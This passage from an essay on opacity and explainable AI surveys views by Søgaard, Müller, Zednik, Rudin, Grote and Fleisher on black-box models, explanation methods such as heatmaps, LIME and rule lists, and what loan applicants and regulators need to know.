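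Duede and Davey think people can still get mathematical knowledge from an opaque system if it outputs a proof and a transparent program checks the proof. Partial transparency is enough in this case, since only the checker has to be transparent. A bank screening loan applicants has no equivalent check, because no program can verify that a rejected applicant would have defaulted.

Rabiza, in a preprint on mechanistic explanation, proposes looking for the intermediate description in a network's components. A researcher would identify the units, layers, circuits or patterns of activation that matter and work out what each one does. This may succeed for some networks, but training doesn't guarantee that every network has such a description. If a network has no intermediate algorithm, a researcher who fails to find one isn't ignorant of anything, and calling the network "functionally opaque" means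 only that it has no such description. The relevance assumption could then be false, because it requires that there be elements to find.

### Søgaard on inference and training

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, separates two questions that Creel's functional transparency covers. A network is *inference-opaque* if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is *training-opaque* if they can't say how its parameters came from its training data. He then takes five properties of deep networks that other writers have blamed for opacity and asks which are sufficient to produce each kind.

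| Property | Meaning | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Very many parameters | Yes | No |
| Continuity | Calculates with continuous values, not symbols | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | Output need not change in proportion to input | No | No |
| Instrumentality | Internal variables have no defined meaning | No | No |
| Incrementality | Training uses small batches of data in a random order | No | Yes, unless the order can't affect the result |

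His test is to take a model that people find clear, such as a small decision tree, and add one property to see whether it becomes opaque. A tree that sorts people by whether they are over a certain height and age uses continuous values and is still easy to follow. A simple tax system in which a rate applies only above a threshold is nonlinear, and people understand it. For internal variables, he compares a hidden unit to mass, which we can treat as shorthand for volume times density. The comparison is not quite fair, since we already have a concept of mass and may have none for what a hidden unit computes.

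Size, by contrast, can make a model hard to follow even if it only adds up the weights of words. In a film review of 50 words, a reader can see four positive words outweigh two negative ones, but as reviews get longer, the relevant words eventually outnumber what anyone can keep in mind. This argument concerns the number of features that affect one case, not the number of parameters in the model. Burrell's spam filter could have a weight for every word in a large vocabulary, and we could still explain how it classified a three-word email. Nonlinearity adds to the problem because it can prevent us from considering the features one at a time. In reply to worries about combined properties, Søgaard says he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. If he is right, a model has to be large to be opaque, but two models of the same size may still differ greatly in how opaque they are.

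Making a network linear or replacing its continuous values with symbols therefore won't make it clear unless the result is also small. Researchers can sometimes remove 19 out of every 20 parameters with little loss of performance, but a network with a million parameters would still have 50,000, which could be too many to understand. Søgaard recommends balancing an explanation's size against its faithfulness, as one does when summarising a long novel. This is a cautious form of the reduction assumption, and he supports it with evidence that small models can often reproduce much of what large ones do.

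Training-opacity doesn't depend on size. Even a network with two parameters can have it, because thousands of records may have altered each parameter in an order that nobody stored. A very large model may lack it if each parameter is a simple count from the data. Søgaard thinks a stored history would make the training accessible, although summarising that history would be very hard.

*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* is more pessimistic, because even developers with full access to the training can't foresee how it will go. In one experiment it cites, researchers drew a network's starting weights from two distributions of the same type with different settings, and the resulting test errors differed by up to 12 per cent. In another, an invisible change to a single training image reversed the network's predictions on 16 of 30 test images. The paper concludes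 that some opacity may be irreducible, and that trying to reduce it by any means except building interpretable models "might be a pipe dream". The experiments show that training is hard to predict, which supports the first conclusion better than the second. An unpredictable process can still produce a model whose outputs people can explain, such as a network that ends up following the bank's three-condition rule.

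### Müller's deep opacity

Müller distinguishes three kinds of opacity. A bank could end shallow opacity by sharing its reasons, and research might reduce standard opacity, but even the best experts can't remove deep opacity. His examples of deep opacity are whether someone could identify the people in an anonymous data set and what anyone could infer from the data. An expert can test what today's methods reveal, but not what future methods would reveal or what someone could learn by combining the data with another set. A person's nationality usually gives away little, but it may be enough to identify her if nobody else in the data shares it. Nobody can therefore honestly guarantee anonymity, and people who consent to the use of their data can't know what they are agreeing to.

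Müller extends this to XAI through the idea of justification. When a bank refuses a credit card, the customer wants to know the causes of the refusal and also the reasons that would justify it, and XAI is supposed to enable the bank's staff to give those reasons. People can't justify judgements about things they can't know, so in his view deep opacity defeats both the purpose of XAI and the standard privacy protections.

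The argument is convincing about anonymity and consent but weaker about the credit card. The customer is asking about one output that an existing model has already computed from existing data, and no future method will change how the model produced it. She faces standard opacity, and Müller says only that people can't easily relieve this kind. Deep opacity would matter if she asked the bank to promise that nobody could ever infer her religion from her file.

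Müller also describes a technique that makes some such promises possible. Suppose researchers want to know how many people have missed a loan payment. Each person secretly tosses a coin, then answers truthfully on heads and says yes or no at random on tails. If 40 per cent of people say yes, about 25 percentage points of that come from random answers and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so the researchers can estimate that 30 per cent have missed a payment. A yes from any one person is weak evidence that she has missed a payment, and no later analysis of the answers can make it stronger. Experts can therefore know in advance how much anyone could learn from the answers, so deep opacity depends partly on how people collect data. The technique works for research on populations, but a bank can't use it to decide on a loan, because it needs to know whether the particular applicant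 missed a payment.

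## Zednik on which elements of a system explain it, and to whom

Creel's three kinds of transparency suit a scientist or programmer who wants to check a program. A bank teller, an applicant and a regulator have other questions about it. Humphreys' definition of opacity doesn't help sort these questions, because it leaves open which elements of a system are "epistemically relevant". Zednik tries to specify them. He says an element may be a step in turning inputs into outputs or a momentary change in the system's state. It is epistemically relevant to someone if she can cite it to explain another element or the system's output.

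Zednik adds that she must already know the element. Taken literally, this would make opacity impossible, because an element would become relevant only once she knew it, and so she could never be ignorant of a relevant element. He presumably means elements that she could cite if she learned of them.

### Why parameter values are often the wrong elements

Developers usually have all of a model's parameter values, yet Zednik points out that they are often the first to ask for further explanation. The values interact, so a developer can't tell in advance whether changing one will transform the model's behaviour or make no noticeable difference. What a network has learned may also not correspond to any single parameter. And many people who deal with a system are unable or unwilling to study its parameters.

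Parameter values are still relevant to some people. We can explain why a computer is in a certain state by citing the magnetisation of its hardware registers, the string of binary digits they store, or the goal that the string represents. Similarly, we can explain what a person does by citing her neurons, the computations her brain carries out, or her beliefs and desires. Zednik regards physical, mathematical and representational elements as equally real, and explanations that cite them as equally legitimate, but he doesn't expect these explanations to be equally useful to everyone. A technician replacing a faulty memory chip needs physical facts that would be no use to a refused applicant.

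Zednik's account looks open to Beisbart's objection that, if a person's interests decide which elements are relevant, every process is clear to someone who doesn't care about it. Zednik can answer that relevance depends on a person's role rather than her curiosity. A bored teller will still enter a date of birth wrongly if she doesn't know that the software expects the order year, month, day. The answer works less well for an applicant, who has no job to do in the system, because what she needs to know depends on what she wants to achieve.

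### Six roles and four questions

Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, argued that we should not ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguished six roles, which Zednik applies to the bank's loan-risk model:

- *Creators* design, build and maintain the model.
- *Operators*, such as bank tellers, enter the inputs and receive the outputs.
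- *Executors*, such as back-office staff, use the outputs to make decisions.
- *Decision-subjects* are the people whom the decisions affect, in this case the applicants.
- *Data-subjects* are the people whose records went into the training data, in this case earlier applicants.
- *Examiners*, such as regulators, audit or investigate the system.

People in different roles need to know different things. An executor who doesn't know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk can't make a sensible decision. A regulator can't identify discrimination unless she can find out whether the model associates a foreign place of birth with risk. An engineer who has to remove that association needs to know which variables inside the model produce it.

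Zednik describes these differences in general terms using the three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr set out in 1982. Marr meant them to apply to anything that processes information, including the human visual system, the housefly and the supermarket cash register.

The *computational level* covers questions about what a system does and why. What it does is map inputs to outputs, and Zednik calls this mapping f. Explaining why it does this means identifying the regularity in the world, f′, that f tracks. Suppose the model returns a risk of 0.30 for applicants who earn £20,000 and 0.08 for those who earn £60,000. These pairs of income and risk are part of f. If about 30 per cent of past borrowers on the lower income defaulted, and about 8 per cent of those on the higher income, these rates are part of f′. The match between the model's estimates and the default rates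 explains why it gives those estimates.

At the *algorithmic level*, people ask *how* the system gets from input to output, and the answer describes the states and steps in between. Zednik imagines that the loan model combines its inputs into categories like character traits. The model might classify an applicant who once lost money in a Ponzi scheme as foolhardy, and therefore as a high risk. At the *implementational level*, people ask *where* in the hardware these steps take place.

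| Question | Level | What an answer describes | Example from the loan model | Who mainly asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What? | Computational | Which output goes with which input | These entries give a risk of 0.794 | Operators |
| Why? | Computational | The regularity in the world that the outputs track | People on low incomes have defaulted more often | Executors, examiners, data-subjects, decision-subjects |
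| How? | Algorithmic | The states and steps between input and output | A learned category such as "foolhardy" | Creators |
| Where? | Implementational | The physical parts that carry out the steps | The chip that stores the category | Creators |

The pairings are not strict. Investigators of a self-driving car crash may need to know where in the wreck to find the last data the car processed. Applicants may want to know in which country a company stores their records. The answer shows which law applies but doesn't explain the model's behaviour. Zednik also assigns examiners why-questions in his main discussion but how-questions in his conclusion. They plausibly need answers to both. A regulator can find out whether birthplace affects the score by changing the birthplace and running the model again, but she may have to examine the model's internal states to find out whether it has inferred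 birthplace from other features.

### Looking out at the world

People in four of the six roles mainly ask why-questions. Zednik concludes that making a system transparent to them means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned or now operates, rather than "looking inside". A loan applicant, for example, wants to know about incomes and defaults and has no use for the variable that stores her income.

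This loosens the relevance assumption, which is that what needs explaining lies in the elements of the algorithm. It also goes beyond Zednik's own definition, since the default rate among past borrowers is neither a step in the model's calculation nor one of its states. This extension seems worthwhile, since in Lipton's pneumonia case the doctor needed to know about a treatment that was not in the model either.

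A why-answer that cites a regularity in the world also has to show that the model tracks it. Otherwise, a bank could truthfully tell an applicant that people on low incomes default more often, even if its model refused her because of her address. So someone first has to establish what the model does, at least by running it on different inputs.

A system can be faulty even when f and f′ match completely. Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, cites a study of systems that disadvantaged Black patients by allocating healthcare according to predicted cost. Such a system might predict costs perfectly. The fault lay in people's decision, before training began, to use cost as a measure of how much patients would benefit from care. Kasirzadeh therefore wants explanations to cover the choice of features, the training data and the quantity that training optimised. In her example, a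 company's software rejects a job candidate called Nora, and changing any of these might have changed the result.

She accepts that this "maximalist" conception is unnecessary for tasks such as sorting pictures of dogs by breed. But where the stakes are high, the conception makes so many facts relevant that Nora would still need someone to pick out the ones that matter to her.

### How Zednik grades three techniques

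Zednik uses the four questions to assess existing methods. One is the heatmap, a picture showing how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces heatmaps for neural networks by working backwards from the output. It divides the responsibility for each unit's activity among the units that fed into it, until every pixel of the input image has a share.

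Heatmaps give detailed answers to what-questions. Suppose the loan model returns a surprisingly high risk, and a heatmap shows that the date of birth contributed a lot to this result and the surname only a little. The teller should then suspect a wrongly formatted date of birth before a misspelt surname. A developer might use a heatmap to find pixels at the edge of an image that the system can ignore.

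Zednik thinks a heatmap can answer a why-question only if the highlighted pixels together look like something we recognise. In his example, a network reads a handwritten 2 and the highlighted pixels resemble a 2, so he concludes that the network answered "2" because the image shows a 2. He contrasts this with a well-known and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones by the weather, because the friendly tanks were photographed on a sunny day. A heatmap would probably have highlighted the clouds.

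The tank example is more convincing than the digit example. An image of a handwritten 2 contains little except the 2, so a method that merely highlighted ink would produce much the same picture. Highlighted clouds would be informative because the photographs also contained tanks. A heatmap may therefore be better for raising a suspicion than for confirming that a system works as intended. Zednik also notes that heatmaps are of limited use when a network relies on patterns that people don't recognise. He suggests trying LIME in such cases, though he grants that its approximations may misrepresent the system.

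He turns to *feature detectors* to answer how-questions. A group of units is a feature detector if it responds to some feature reliably, and more so than any other group, and if it makes a real difference to the output. Bau and colleagues looked for such groups in networks that generate realistic images, such as pictures of churches and their surroundings, and found units whose activity correlated with trees. When they switched off, or ablated, these units, the trees disappeared from the images, and when they activated the units, trees appeared. They also removed unwanted patterns by switching off the units responsible, without spoiling the rest of the image. Zednik remarks that "feature-generators" would be a better name, since these networks generate images.

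The ablations are better evidence than a heatmap that only looks right. If the units had just happened to be active whenever trees appeared, switching them off would have left the trees in place. But the method works only if people can name the feature and a fairly small group of units represents it, and a network may instead spread its representations over a whole layer.

*Diagnostic classifiers* can handle representations that are spread out in this way. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema studied networks that read an arithmetic expression from left to right and work out its value. For 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), a network could follow either of two strategies:

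- A *recursive* strategy completes each bracket before using its result. It calculates 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
- A *cumulative* strategy keeps a running total and reverses signs where the brackets require it. It calculates 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

Both strategies give −1 in the end, but their intermediate results differ. Just after reading the 3, a network that works recursively should hold −1, and one that works cumulatively should hold 6. The researchers trained a second network, the diagnostic classifier, to read such values from the activity of the first network's hidden units. The classifier's outputs fitted the cumulative strategy better.

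Zednik counts this as an answer to a how-question, but sees two disadvantages. Researchers have to know beforehand which strategies the network might be using, and a better fit to one of two candidates doesn't rule out a third. They also can't use the classifier to intervene. It shows that the running total can be read from the network's activity, but the network might not use that information to reach its answer. Zednik requires a feature detector to make a difference to the answer, and this method doesn't test for that.

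### Good explanations and satisfying ones

Zednik wants to say how XAI *ought* to explain, so it matters whether he can distinguish good explanations from merely satisfying ones. In principle he can, because he requires people to gain knowledge, and nobody can know something false. But when he grades techniques, he mostly asks which question each one addresses and seldom how often its answers are wrong. For example, he uses the digit heatmap's resemblance to a 2 as evidence that f tracks f′, although the resemblance is evidence about how the picture looks to us.

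Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations*, find a similar reliance on appearances in the original paper on LRP. They examine what the inventors of XAI methods assume about whether a model's behaviour has a correct explanation, independent of the people looking at it, and about how anyone could come to know it. Four methods that all work backwards through a network end up under four different labels:

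| Method | What its inventors count as an explanation | How they support it | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | The model's slope at the input | The slope follows from the model by calculus | Logical positivist |
| Grad-CAM | The image region that matters most in a network's later layers | The region coincides with the object in the picture | Contemporary realist |
| LRP | Scores for pixels that add up to roughly the output | The pictures look right to people | Interpretive |
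| Integrated Gradients | A comparison with a baseline input | The method has desirable formal properties | Postmodern |

On this classification, someone who uses LRP treats explanations as existing only in the human mind. Mattioli and colleagues warn that comparisons between methods with different labels may be meaningless. They also advise medical researchers, who assume that facts are independent of the observer, to use only methods compatible with that assumption.

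The classification is less firm than it looks. LRP's scores add up to roughly the model's output, and so do SHAP's, yet Mattioli and colleagues class SHAP as realist. Comparison with a baseline doesn't make an explanation less factual either. The Shapley value of 2/3 for the applicant's guarantor depends on the baseline, but everyone who uses that baseline will calculate 2/3. A researcher can also delete the pixels that LRP highlights and see whether the output changes, whatever LRP's inventors believed about explanation. Mattioli and colleagues concede that later work may support a method on grounds its inventors didn't use. Their analysis is most useful as a reminder to check what evidence a method's inventors gave for it. If the evidence was that the heatmaps looked right, users have little reason yet to treat them as facts about the model.

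Kasirzadeh would add ethical values to the standards for a good explanation. She supposes that the software rejected Nora for being a woman. She says this explanation would not be a good one, even if it were true and Nora understood it, because the software should never have used Nora's gender. This confuses the quality of the explanation with the quality of the decision. A true account of the discrimination would still be a good explanation, and Nora would need it to complain about the decision.

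### Whether a role determines what someone needs

Zednik acknowledges that people in the same role differ in knowledge and preferences, but sets these differences aside. Tomsett and colleagues had already found the roles hard to assign, since one person can have several. They also debated whether the doctor or the patient is the executor when the two use a model's advice to choose a treatment.

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, object that lists of roles confuse what people know with what they need. A doctor and her patient may both act on a model's output, but they probably need different explanations because only the doctor has studied medicine. People in nearly every role want to know whether a model is biased, and an activist may want to run test cases, which is listed as a task for developers only.

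Suresh and colleagues instead describe people by their formal, practical and personal knowledge of machine learning, the subject matter and the wider social setting, and list people's goals separately. They were able to describe the users in 58 papers this way, so their vocabulary is broad enough, but this doesn't show that it leads to better explanations.

In interviews for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) found that what industry practitioners mean by interpretability depends partly on their role, but also on the stage of the project and on what they work out with colleagues in other roles.

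Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people, including job-seekers, employment counsellors and retired people. Each considered one system, either an algorithm that predicts people's chances of employment or a health wristband for elderly people in care, and had to decide whether an institution should adopt it. Participants could ask anything they liked. They asked 187 questions about the system itself, such as its features and errors, though many of these came only after the researchers gave them a list of typical questions. Another 89 questions were about how people would use the system, 69 about its purpose and context, and 43 about its data.

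What people asked depended heavily on the application. Of 31 questions about input features, 28 concerned the employment algorithm, while 30 of 31 questions about day-to-day operation concerned the wristband. People who thought a system risky tended to ask about the intentions behind it, and those who saw little risk asked how it worked. Zednik's four questions do not obviously cover the institution's intentions, because his why-question concerns the system's behaviour, not the reasons for buying it. Because the participants were judging a proposal, the study is only indirect evidence about what people want to know after a refusal.

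### What an applicant needs to contest a refusal

An applicant refused by a bank may want any of three things, though her role is the same in each case. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote 2026) distinguishes them. She may want to know whether the bank is justified in using the model at all. She may want *recourse*, which means learning what to change so that a future application succeeds. Or she may want to *contest* the decision, for which she needs information that gives her grounds to demand that the bank revoke it.

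Zednik holds that decision-subjects need answers to why-questions and the law gives them no claim to what-answers or how-answers. He finds this reasonable because an applicant's data belong to her, while the structures and processes that represent them belong to the company. But who owns these things doesn't determine what she needs to know. Tomsett and colleagues are more cautious, and expect that a decision-subject may want to challenge a decision and that information about a system's internal workings or training data may be important to her in some situations.

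Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, separate the ways in which a decision based on a threshold can be wrong, which helps to show what she would need. Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.8. A refusal is *normatively* incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. It is *epistemically* incorrect if people with her features repay with a probability above 0.8, say 0.85, but the bank's model estimates 0.75 or the bank has recorded her features wrongly.

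They argue that common XAI methods rarely establish either kind of error. Suppose LIME indicates that asking for a larger loan would raise the applicant's chance of approval. This conflicts with common sense, so the model is probably wrong somewhere near her case. But it may be too generous to people who ask for more, and right about her. Freiesleben and colleagues name three kinds of evidence that would give the bank a reason to reverse its decision by its own standards:

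- The bank has used incorrect information about her.
- It has ignored other evidence about her that would overturn the result.
- Other models, as well supported as the bank's, give a different prediction for her.

Disagreement between models is the most doubtful of the three. Equally good models will often disagree about applicants close to the threshold, and a bank that approved all such applicants would in effect lower its threshold.

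None of this evidence answers a how-question. Showing that the bank's information is wrong requires the values that the model received, which are part of the answer to a what-question, and Zednik assigns what-questions to tellers. Huang and Grote likewise find counterfactual explanations inefficient for detecting errors in data or computation. If a clerk has mistyped an applicant's income, the bank may truthfully tell the applicant that a smaller loan would have been approved, but this doesn't reveal the mistake. Huang and Grote propose letting applicants submit a limited number of altered versions of their own cases to the model. The applicant could then enter her real income and see whether the decision changed.

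Zednik's example suggests where a how-answer might help. The applicant who lost money in a Ponzi scheme could object that being a victim of fraud doesn't make her foolhardy, even if the bank told her only that the fraud had counted against her. But if the model had inferred foolhardiness from a complicated combination of ordinary facts, no single fact would give her grounds to object, and someone would have to find the category of foolhardiness inside the model. An examiner could do this for her. So an applicant can contest many errors without knowing how the model works, but she needs more than the why-answers that Zednik assigns to her.

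### Marr's levels and learned systems

Marr's levels describe a finished system, and Zednik separates the program that a network runs from the procedure that trained it. This leaves no clear place for the question of how a network came to have its parameter values, which Søgaard calls training-opacity. An answer to a why-question covers part of this by citing regularities in the training data, but it omits the order in which the data were presented and the quantity that developers chose to optimise.

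The implementational level also fits learned systems loosely. Neurons are physical parts of a brain, but a unit in a network that runs on ordinary chips is a number that the software may store in different places between runs. When Bau and colleagues found the units for trees, they located them in the network but not in any hardware. Zednik therefore counts their result mainly as a how-answer, and as a where-answer only if engineers build the network into special chips with a physical component for each unit.

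The algorithmic level raises the same problem as Creel's functional transparency, because a trained network may have no program that people would recognise. Arithmetic is a favourable case because people had already worked out two strategies that a network might follow, whereas nobody has a comparable list for judging loan applicants.

Zednik admits that current techniques may be limited in scope for this reason, and again looks to cognitive science, where many researchers no longer insist that every variable in a model of the brain represent something recognisable. They idealise, approximate and reduce dimensions until they can predict a system's behaviour and intervene on it. He suggests that XAI might do the same, and that laypeople might then have to rely on experts who have mastered the mathematics, as courts rely on expert witnesses. A refused applicant would then depend on an account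 that she could not check and that the expert knew to be an approximation.

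## The dispute over whether simplified explanations explain

Zednik accepts that laypeople may have to rely on explanations that experts know to be approximate. Some philosophers and computer scientists doubt that such approximations explain anything. A manager who rejects a candidate on impulse may later cite his poor references. If the references played no part in her decision, she has rationalised it without explaining it. The critics think post hoc methods likewise rationalise a black box's outputs without explaining them. Babic, Gerke and colleagues warn in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that these methods give users only "ersatz understanding", a false sense that they understand the system better.

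Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this the rationalisation objection. Before answering it, he puts it in what he considers its strongest form:

1. The model that supplies the explanation works differently from the black box.
2. It also sometimes gives a different output.
3. An explanation with both of these defects probably doesn't provide much understanding.
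4. Therefore, post hoc explanations don't provide much understanding.

Fleisher accepts that LIME's short linear formula works nothing like a deep network and sometimes gives a different output from the network it imitates. He denies that these differences prevent understanding.

### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, turns the objection into a dilemma. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

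1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that reproduces most of its behaviour.
2. If the second model matches the black box perfectly, developers can use it and discard the black box.
3. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong about some cases, and a user can't tell whether hers is one of them.
4. A user who can't tell this can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the black box either.
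5. Therefore, developers should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

The claim about perfect matches is right for the bank whose network has learned the three-condition rule, because the bank could replace the network with the points system and lose nothing.

Rudin's claim about imperfect matches is less secure. She says that if a surrogate's output matches the black box's 90 per cent of the time, a tenth of the explanations are wrong. But the bank has both outputs for every applicant, so it can withhold the explanation whenever they differ. It still can't tell by comparing outputs whether the surrogate relies on the same features as the model.

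Rudin considers this the more important problem. Suppose a model predicts from a person's age and criminal record whether the police will arrest her again, and never uses race. In the American data that Rudin has studied, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race could reproduce many of the model's predictions. A defendant who was given the surrogate as an explanation would wrongly conclude that the model predicted her arrest because she is black. Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model to the COMPAS risk score, found that race mattered in the linear model, and concluded that COMPAS used race too. Her criticism doesn't affect the unequal error rates that Kroll discusses, because ProPublica could measure those without knowing which features COMPAS uses. She would call most surrogates "summaries of predictions", and Chen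 and colleagues, her co-authors on the lending model, adopted that name for their own software's output.

An accurate explanation may also contain too little information to be useful. Rudin prints two almost identical heatmaps of the same photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The heatmaps show which parts of the photograph the network used, but not why it assigned one label rather than the other.

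A defender of post hoc methods can deny that an explanation has to be a second model. For example, a bank can tell a successful loan applicant that it would have refused her without a guarantor, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it once. The statement is true even though nobody could use it in place of the model, so an incomplete explanation can still be correct. Rudin separately objects to counterfactual statements like this because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. A small reduction in debt may be easy for one applicant and impossible for another. This is a good reason to offer several counterfactuals, but it doesn't make any of them false.

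### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

Someone could accept the argument from fidelity and still prefer a black box because it makes fewer mistakes. Rudin replies that it is a myth that more interpretable models are always less accurate. She makes this claim mainly for structured data with naturally meaningful features, such as age or the number of earlier arrests.

Her best-known example is a rule list that a program called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. CORELS searches for the list that minimises

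(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when doing so lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Florida data in under a minute. The resulting list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A long questionnaire has other drawbacks. Rudin points out that if clerks mistype 1 per cent of the answers, more than half of the forms will contain an error. With 130 answers and independent errors, about 73 per cent of forms would. Judges also have to combine the score with facts it leaves out, such as the seriousness of the current crime. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know COMPAS omits this. The CORELS list omits it too, but anyone who read the list would see that immediately.

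But COMPAS is a poor stand-in for a deep network. Rudin acknowledges that experts designed it without machine learning and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that three rules can do as well as a long, secret questionnaire. To compare interpretable models with complex ones, she relies on other studies of recidivism, which found little difference between standard and interpretable machine learning methods.

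She also describes a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by interpreting the results, then finding and correcting mistakes in the data. Interpretability can therefore improve accuracy in a way that comparing algorithms on fixed data does not show. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke model by Letham and colleagues that performed as well as the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to interpret as doctors' usual scoring methods. The paper presents the model as a success for XAI, but the model is interpretable by design, so it supports Rudin's position and not the case for post hoc methods.

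Rudin explains these results with what she calls the Rashomon set, meaning all the models whose accuracy is close to the best available:

1. A limited amount of data often allows many different models to be almost equally accurate.
2. A large and varied set of models probably includes some that people can follow.
3. Therefore, an accurate and interpretable model often exists.

A sceptic can deny that a large set of nearly equivalent models will contain an interpretable one. There may be millions of such networks for reading X-rays, all of them incomprehensible. Rudin presents her argument as a theory that fits what she has seen, and adds that good interpretable models may be hard to find even where they exist.

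Rudin suggests that for certain high-stakes decisions, no organisation should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The proposal doesn't depend on how often such interpretable models exist. A weaker version would require the organisation to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so that others could see how much accuracy the black box added. Rudin thinks some such requirement is necessary because companies can sell access to a secret model but would struggle to charge for a model made of three published rules. She concedes that if governments applied the stronger requirement too broadly, companies might withdraw from areas where machine learning would benefit society.

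### Grote's reply from medicine

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, the philosopher Thomas Grote (2023) agrees with much of this but doubts that simple models are good enough for medicine. He notes that nearly all the recent breakthroughs in medical machine learning have come from deep learning, much of it applied to images. He separates *strong* interpretability by design, which uses simple models, from a *moderate* kind, which builds interpretable parts into a deep network. He suspects that the strong kind isn't feasible in much of medicine, and so he questions the premise that developers can usually find a simple model that performs as well as the black box.

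Even when a model is accurate, Grote wants to know what it relies on, both to judge whether it will work elsewhere and to help clinicians decide when to overrule it. In one study he cites, networks that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays were highly accurate but often relied on text printed on the image, the image's edges or the position of the patient's shoulders. Such a network may fail in a hospital that labels its X-rays differently. Grote grants that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere. A developer could in theory train the model on data from every kind of hospital instead, but medical data are scarce and privacy rules make them hard to share.

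Heatmaps can expose a network that relies on text printed in the image, but they are less help to a clinician. If the heatmap highlights a region that doctors normally ignore, the clinician can't tell whether the network has made a mistake or found a sign of disease that doctors had missed.

Grote is more hopeful about the moderate kind. Rudin describes an early version that classifies birds. During training, the network picks out prototypes, which are typical parts of training images, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It then compares parts of a new photograph with these prototypes and chooses a species by adding up the weighted similarities. The explanation it gives is therefore part of the actual calculation. Barnett and colleagues applied the same idea to breast lesions in mammograms. Grote and Buchholz report in *Shaking up the dogma* that the mammogram model came close to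 the best accuracy then available.

They acknowledge that this changes what "interpretable" means. Ordinary network layers still compute the features that the network compares. A radiologist can see that the network matched a lesion's edge to a certain prototype, but she may not know why the match scored so highly. Prototype networks therefore avoid Rudin's objection that the explanation isn't what the model computes only for the last step of the calculation.

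Grote and Buchholz also argue that developers face a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability only if they can't have both and neither clearly matters more for the task. In credit scoring, developers can often have both, since a simple model can be as accurate as a complex one. They think accuracy clearly matters more for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structures of proteins, because biologists treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment. Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that a trade-off exists in general, and they doubt that anyone could easily supply one while "interpretability" has no precise definition. A particular task may still involve a trade-off, and developers can find out only by building a simple model and a complex one and comparing them.

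### Explanations as idealisations

Fleisher's reply to the rationalisation objection is that science is full of explanations that are false in places. His argument has this structure:

1. Idealised scientific models misrepresent how things work and make some wrong predictions.
2. They still give people a significant degree of understanding.
3. Post hoc explanations can misrepresent a black box in a relevantly similar way.
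4. Therefore, post hoc explanations can provide understanding.

One of his examples is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P and volume V to its amount n and temperature T, with R a constant. The law ignores the space that molecules take up and the attraction between them. The van der Waals equation corrects for both by adding two constants that depend on the gas. For one mole of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin, the pressures given by the two equations differ by about 0.4 per cent in a 24.6-litre container, but in a half-litre container the ideal gas law gives a pressure about 25 per cent too high. A student who learns the simple law still understands something about why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside.

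Fleisher says that someone has understanding if they accept an explanation that contains information about causal patterns and can use that information, so he means more than a feeling of insight. A causal pattern is a regularity, possibly with exceptions, in how changing one thing changes another.

He names three benefits of idealisations, which he also treats as signs that a falsehood is an idealisation and not a mistake. Idealisations *simplify*, as the gas law does. They *flag* what makes no important difference, as when a physicist sets the attraction between molecules to zero and her readers realise that it hardly matters. And they *focus* attention on one pattern by removing others that do matter. His example of focusing is a model of vampire bats, which feed companions that have failed to find blood. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. Both assumptions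 are far from true, but they let biologists isolate how sharing food benefits a bat when others share with it in return.

Fleisher finds all three in LIME. It produces a short linear formula, greys out the parts of an image that didn't matter, and focuses on small changes to the input, the ones an applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The opponents' best response is to deny that LIME misrepresents a model in the way the gas law misrepresents a gas. The comparison is weakest for flagging. A physicist who sets the attraction between molecules to zero has evidence that its effect is small in the conditions she cares about. LIME may give a feature zero weight only because the user limited the length of the explanation. The one-feature explanation for the applicant with all three advantages left out income and debt for this reason, although they were enough to secure her loan without the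 guarantor.

Fleisher admits that simplification is weak evidence too, because plain mistakes can also make a model simpler. He counts his three signs as evidence only when a model already succeeds in other ways, such as by making accurate predictions, so they can't show by themselves that an explanation is good.

### What separates a good idealisation from a misleading one

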